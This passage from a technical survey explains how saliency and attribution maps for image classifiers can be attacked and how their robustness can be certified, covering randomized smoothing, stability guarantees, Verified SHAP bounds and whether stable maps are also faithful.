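where s is the importance map and D measures how different two maps are. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the top pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates importance in a chosen region. Each follows the gradient of D for 300 steps. In a ReLU network this gradient is zero, because the slopes are constant within each linear piece, so they searched with a smoothed version of the network and then tested the result on the original.

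The attacks were tested on gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (the reference-based method of Shrikumar and colleagues), using 512 ImageNet photographs. Even randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 levels out of 255 left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. The attacks disrupted the maps far more, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

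Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility to curvature and the large number of pixels. In their simplest example, a model g(w · x) with weights w and a nonlinear function g, many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the gradient. However, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so the ranking of the pixels never changes. The ranking can change only if the model's gradient can change direction, as it can for max(x₁, x₂).

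Adversarial training may do little to protect importance maps from attack. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two networks that classify digits and measured what share of the pixels ranked in the top quarter stayed there. The share was 58.5% for an adversarially trained network and 57.3% for an ordinary one. Bansal and colleagues had found the maps of robust networks far more stable, but they tested random noise on photographs, not attacks aimed at the map. Levine and colleagues raised the share above 80% by training against attacks on the map, but this method gave no guarantee.

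### Certificates for the top pixels

To get a guarantee, Levine and colleagues average the map over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. The noisy copies of two nearby images have similar distributions, so the averages cannot differ much. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, Φ the cumulative normal distribution and ρ the largest allowed Euclidean change to the image. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the change can move Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) by at most ρ/σ. In the worst case one pixel's score falls by that much while another's rises, so pixel i provably stays ahead of pixel j if

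Φ(Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ sⱼ.

With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.15, a pixel that scores 0.9 stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.81 or less.

Checking this inequality for the pixels ranked 80th and 120th is enough to prove that at least 80 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100. If fewer than 80 stayed, at least 21 new pixels would enter the top 100, and at least one of the original top 80 would leave. Only 19 pixels rank between 101st and 119th, so some of the new pixels would come from 120th place or lower and overtake one of the original top 80, which the inequality rules out.

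This gave useless guarantees for SmoothGrad itself. With the recommended 50 copies, each average score could be off by 0.395, so two scores had to differ by at least 0.79 before anything could be proved. Using 8,192 copies reduced the error to 0.031, but the guarantees were still poor. Levine and colleagues therefore scored a fixed share of the pixels in each copy, those with the largest gradients, as 1 and the rest as 0, then averaged these scores. A pixel's final score is the proportion of copies in which its gradient is among the largest. This method gave useful guarantees on ImageNet.

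In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) certify an original map without adding noise. A class activation map is a weighted sum of a network's last feature maps. They pass the whole ε-ball through the network to get lower and upper bounds for each position in the map. The top k positions provably stay the same if the smallest lower bound among them is at least the largest upper bound among the rest.

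On traffic sign images, the smallest successful attack was typically four to five times the certified radius. Gu and colleagues also found that the certified radius for the map was almost always smaller than that for the prediction. Their method works well only for small networks and takes about a minute per image.

### Certifying each pixel

A guaranteed overlap of 80% doesn't tell a user which pixels will stay important. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels individually, for maps from any method:

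1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise, using σ = 0.15.
2. Compute the importance map of each copy and mark the top K% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. For each pixel, count how often each mark occurs.
4. Certify the more common mark if a statistical test shows that its probability exceeds a threshold τ, here 75%. Otherwise abstain.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified marks stay the same for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below

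R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

In the max example, with K = 50%, pixel 1 has the larger gradient in about 52% of noisy copies of (0.51, 0.50), so the method abstains on both pixels. For (0.8, 0.5), the share is about 92%, so with enough copies the method can certify pixel 1 as important and pixel 2 as unimportant.

The guarantee covers the result of the vote over noisy copies, not the map of the original image. It also covers only very small changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean change of 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by about a fifteenth of one grey level, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues allowed 8 levels. A higher τ gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 95%, no method had any certified pixels, because the test could not succeed even if all 100 copies agreed. A pixel with a true probability of exactly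 95% would produce that result 0.6% of the time, above the permitted error of 0.1%.

### Twelve methods compared

Anani and colleagues certified maps from 12 methods on five ImageNet networks and measured the share of pixels they could certify. To test localisation, they put four images of different classes in a grid and measured how many of the certified important pixels were in the correct image. To test faithfulness, they deleted the certified important pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell.

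When the methods scored the input pixels directly, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The share was close to zero for the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The few pixels certified for the plain gradient were mostly in the correct image. Deleting the certified pixels lowered confidence most for LRP and RISE.

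Occlusion had a much smaller certified share than RISE, which Anani and colleagues attribute to occlusion's fixed masks. The map's level of detail may also matter. RISE enlarges its masks from a coarse grid, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores and noise mainly affects the edges of bright areas. Consistent with this, all the methods were more robust when Anani and colleagues computed the maps at the network's last feature layer, which is much coarser, and then enlarged them.

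At that layer, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the largest certified shares on convolutional networks, but their localisation was no better than chance. Their maps were a nearly constant grid pattern, so noise hardly affected them. Deleting the certified pixels still lowered confidence steeply, probably because removing a grid of pixels disrupts any photograph. A map can therefore score well on both robustness and deletion without locating the object.

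Anani and colleagues conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. The evidence is weaker for faithfulness than for the other two. A method with few certified pixels has few pixels to delete, so the deletion test for faithfulness partly remeasures the share of pixels that are certified. If the test sets deleted pixels to zero, it also hides them the same way RISE does, which could favour RISE.

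### Adding patches to an explanation

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), Jin, Xue and colleagues certify how often a prediction stays the same when more of the image becomes visible. They divide an image into 196 patches, keep the 49 that a method ranks highest and mask the rest. In one example, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selects, but its prediction changes to "coral reef" when three more patches appear.

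The stability rate is the proportion of ways to add up to r patches that leave the prediction unchanged. For r = 3 there are 529,544 ways, including adding none. Instead of trying them all, Jin and colleagues sample N of them at random. With probability at least 1 − q, the estimated rate is within t of the true rate if

N ≥ ln(2/q) / (2t²).

Soft stability is the probability that the prediction stays the same when randomly chosen patches are added to those the importance map selects. Estimating it from 150 samples gives an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, regardless of network size or the number of patches. Hard stability requires every possible addition to leave the prediction unchanged, and earlier certificates for it required a heavily smoothed, less accurate classifier.

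Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability, but some additions may still change the prediction. If 299 random additions all preserve the prediction, at most 1% of additions change it, with 95% confidence. For r = 3, that 1% could be more than 5,000 additions.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of the methods had higher rates than a random choice of patches. The differences between methods were less clear on a language model. The test suits LIME and SHAP because it masks parts of the image, as they do.

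Jin and colleagues compare each prediction with the prediction for the masked image, not the original. If a network labels the masked image "crossword puzzle" and keeps that label as patches are added back, the explanation counts as stable, even if the network labels the original image differently. Users should therefore also check that the selected patches preserve the original prediction. Soft stability does not guarantee that LIME would select the same patches for a slightly different image.

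### Provable bounds on Shapley values

A map can also be wrong because the program only estimates the scores, as SHAP programs usually do. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute lower and upper limits on the exact Shapley value of a region:

1. Put all combinations of the other regions in one group.
2. Use certified bounds to limit how much revealing the region can change the output, for any combination in the group. To apply these bounds, let each mask value range from 0 to 1.
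3. Multiply the limits by the group's share of the total Shapley weight, and add up the results over all groups.
4. Split a group according to whether another region is visible or hidden, and repeat from step 2.

If a group fixes *a* regions as visible and *b* regions as hidden, its share of the weight is 1 / [(*a* + *b* + 1) × C(*a* + *b*, *a*)].

In the example of the dog that the classifier recognises by either ear, revealing one ear adds between 0 and 10 to the score, so the initial bounds on its Shapley value are 0 and 10. Splitting the combinations of visible regions by whether they include the other ear gives two groups, each with half the weight. The gain is exactly 10 if the other ear is hidden and 0 if it is visible, so the Shapley value is 5. If the image has 64 regions and the other 62 don't matter, exact bounds on these two groups give the value without testing 2⁶³ combinations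 separately.

The times are medians for networks trained on tables of data. The percentages are the largest possible error relative to the network's output, and a dash means the program ran out of time or memory.

| Data | Features | Trying every combination | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
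| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

The number of features is a poor guide to how hard it is to find tight bounds. Verified SHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds for one handwritten digit divided into 64 regions, but failed to find tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features. It could find the exact values for the digit because the output was the same for many combinations of regions. Many of the regions were probably already as black as the baseline.

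A single run of KernelSHAP, the common sampling method, is much faster than Verified SHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. On the three largest datasets with known exact values, KernelSHAP and the newer TreeMSR both ran out of memory before matching the accuracy of Verified SHAP. Running KernelSHAP 100 times to see how much its answers varied took 346 seconds on a mushroom dataset, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds.

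Boetius and colleagues also used the exact values to compare sampling methods. LeverageSHAP, another recent method, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets. Even without sampling error, users must still choose a baseline, and the impossibility results of Bilodeau and colleagues still apply.

### Stable maps and faithful maps

Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because a map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable but contains no information about the network. The grid-like gradient maps that Anani and colleagues found are close to this extreme.

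An unstable map can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly gives the slopes at both the original and the altered image. If the slopes change, a faithful map has to change too, and the instability comes from the network.

But the same network can have stable and unstable maps that are all correct. These are the exact scores for the margin max(x₁, x₂) − 0.2 at two nearly identical images, with ε = 0.1 for the certified scores and σ = 0.15 for SmoothGrad:

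| Score | Image (0.51, 0.50) | Image (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Occlusion to black | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Single-pixel drop | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| EVA | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.10 |
| Shapley value, black baseline | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |

Once the scores are rescaled for display, the first three maps switch completely and the last three hardly change. EVA, Shapley values and SmoothGrad are steadier here because they account for what happens when both pixels change, and the two pixels are almost interchangeable in both images. But the top pixel changes in all six maps, so they would be equally unstable as measured by top-1 overlap. Gu and colleagues reduce this problem with a looser certificate that allows the original top k pixels to drop a few places.

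The stable scores are more useful to someone who wants to know what the network relies on in images like this one. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map for an indistinguishable scan would highlight a different place, the doctor can't safely act on either map, even if both show the slopes correctly.

Smoothing can also make a map more stable but less faithful to the original image. In a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 has a Euclidean length of about 58, almost 600 times the radius that Anani and colleagues certify. Their certified map therefore describes how the network behaves on visibly noisy images. If the network uses different evidence on clean images, the map can be stable but misleading.

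A better test would check that the map changes when the network's behaviour does and stays the same when it doesn't. Randomising the network's weights exposes a constant map, and changing the image can test the other methods. In the max model, the importance should move from pixel 1 to pixel 2 when the image changes from (0.8, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.8). If the map is meant to show what the network relies on across nearby images, the importance should hardly move when the image changes from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51).
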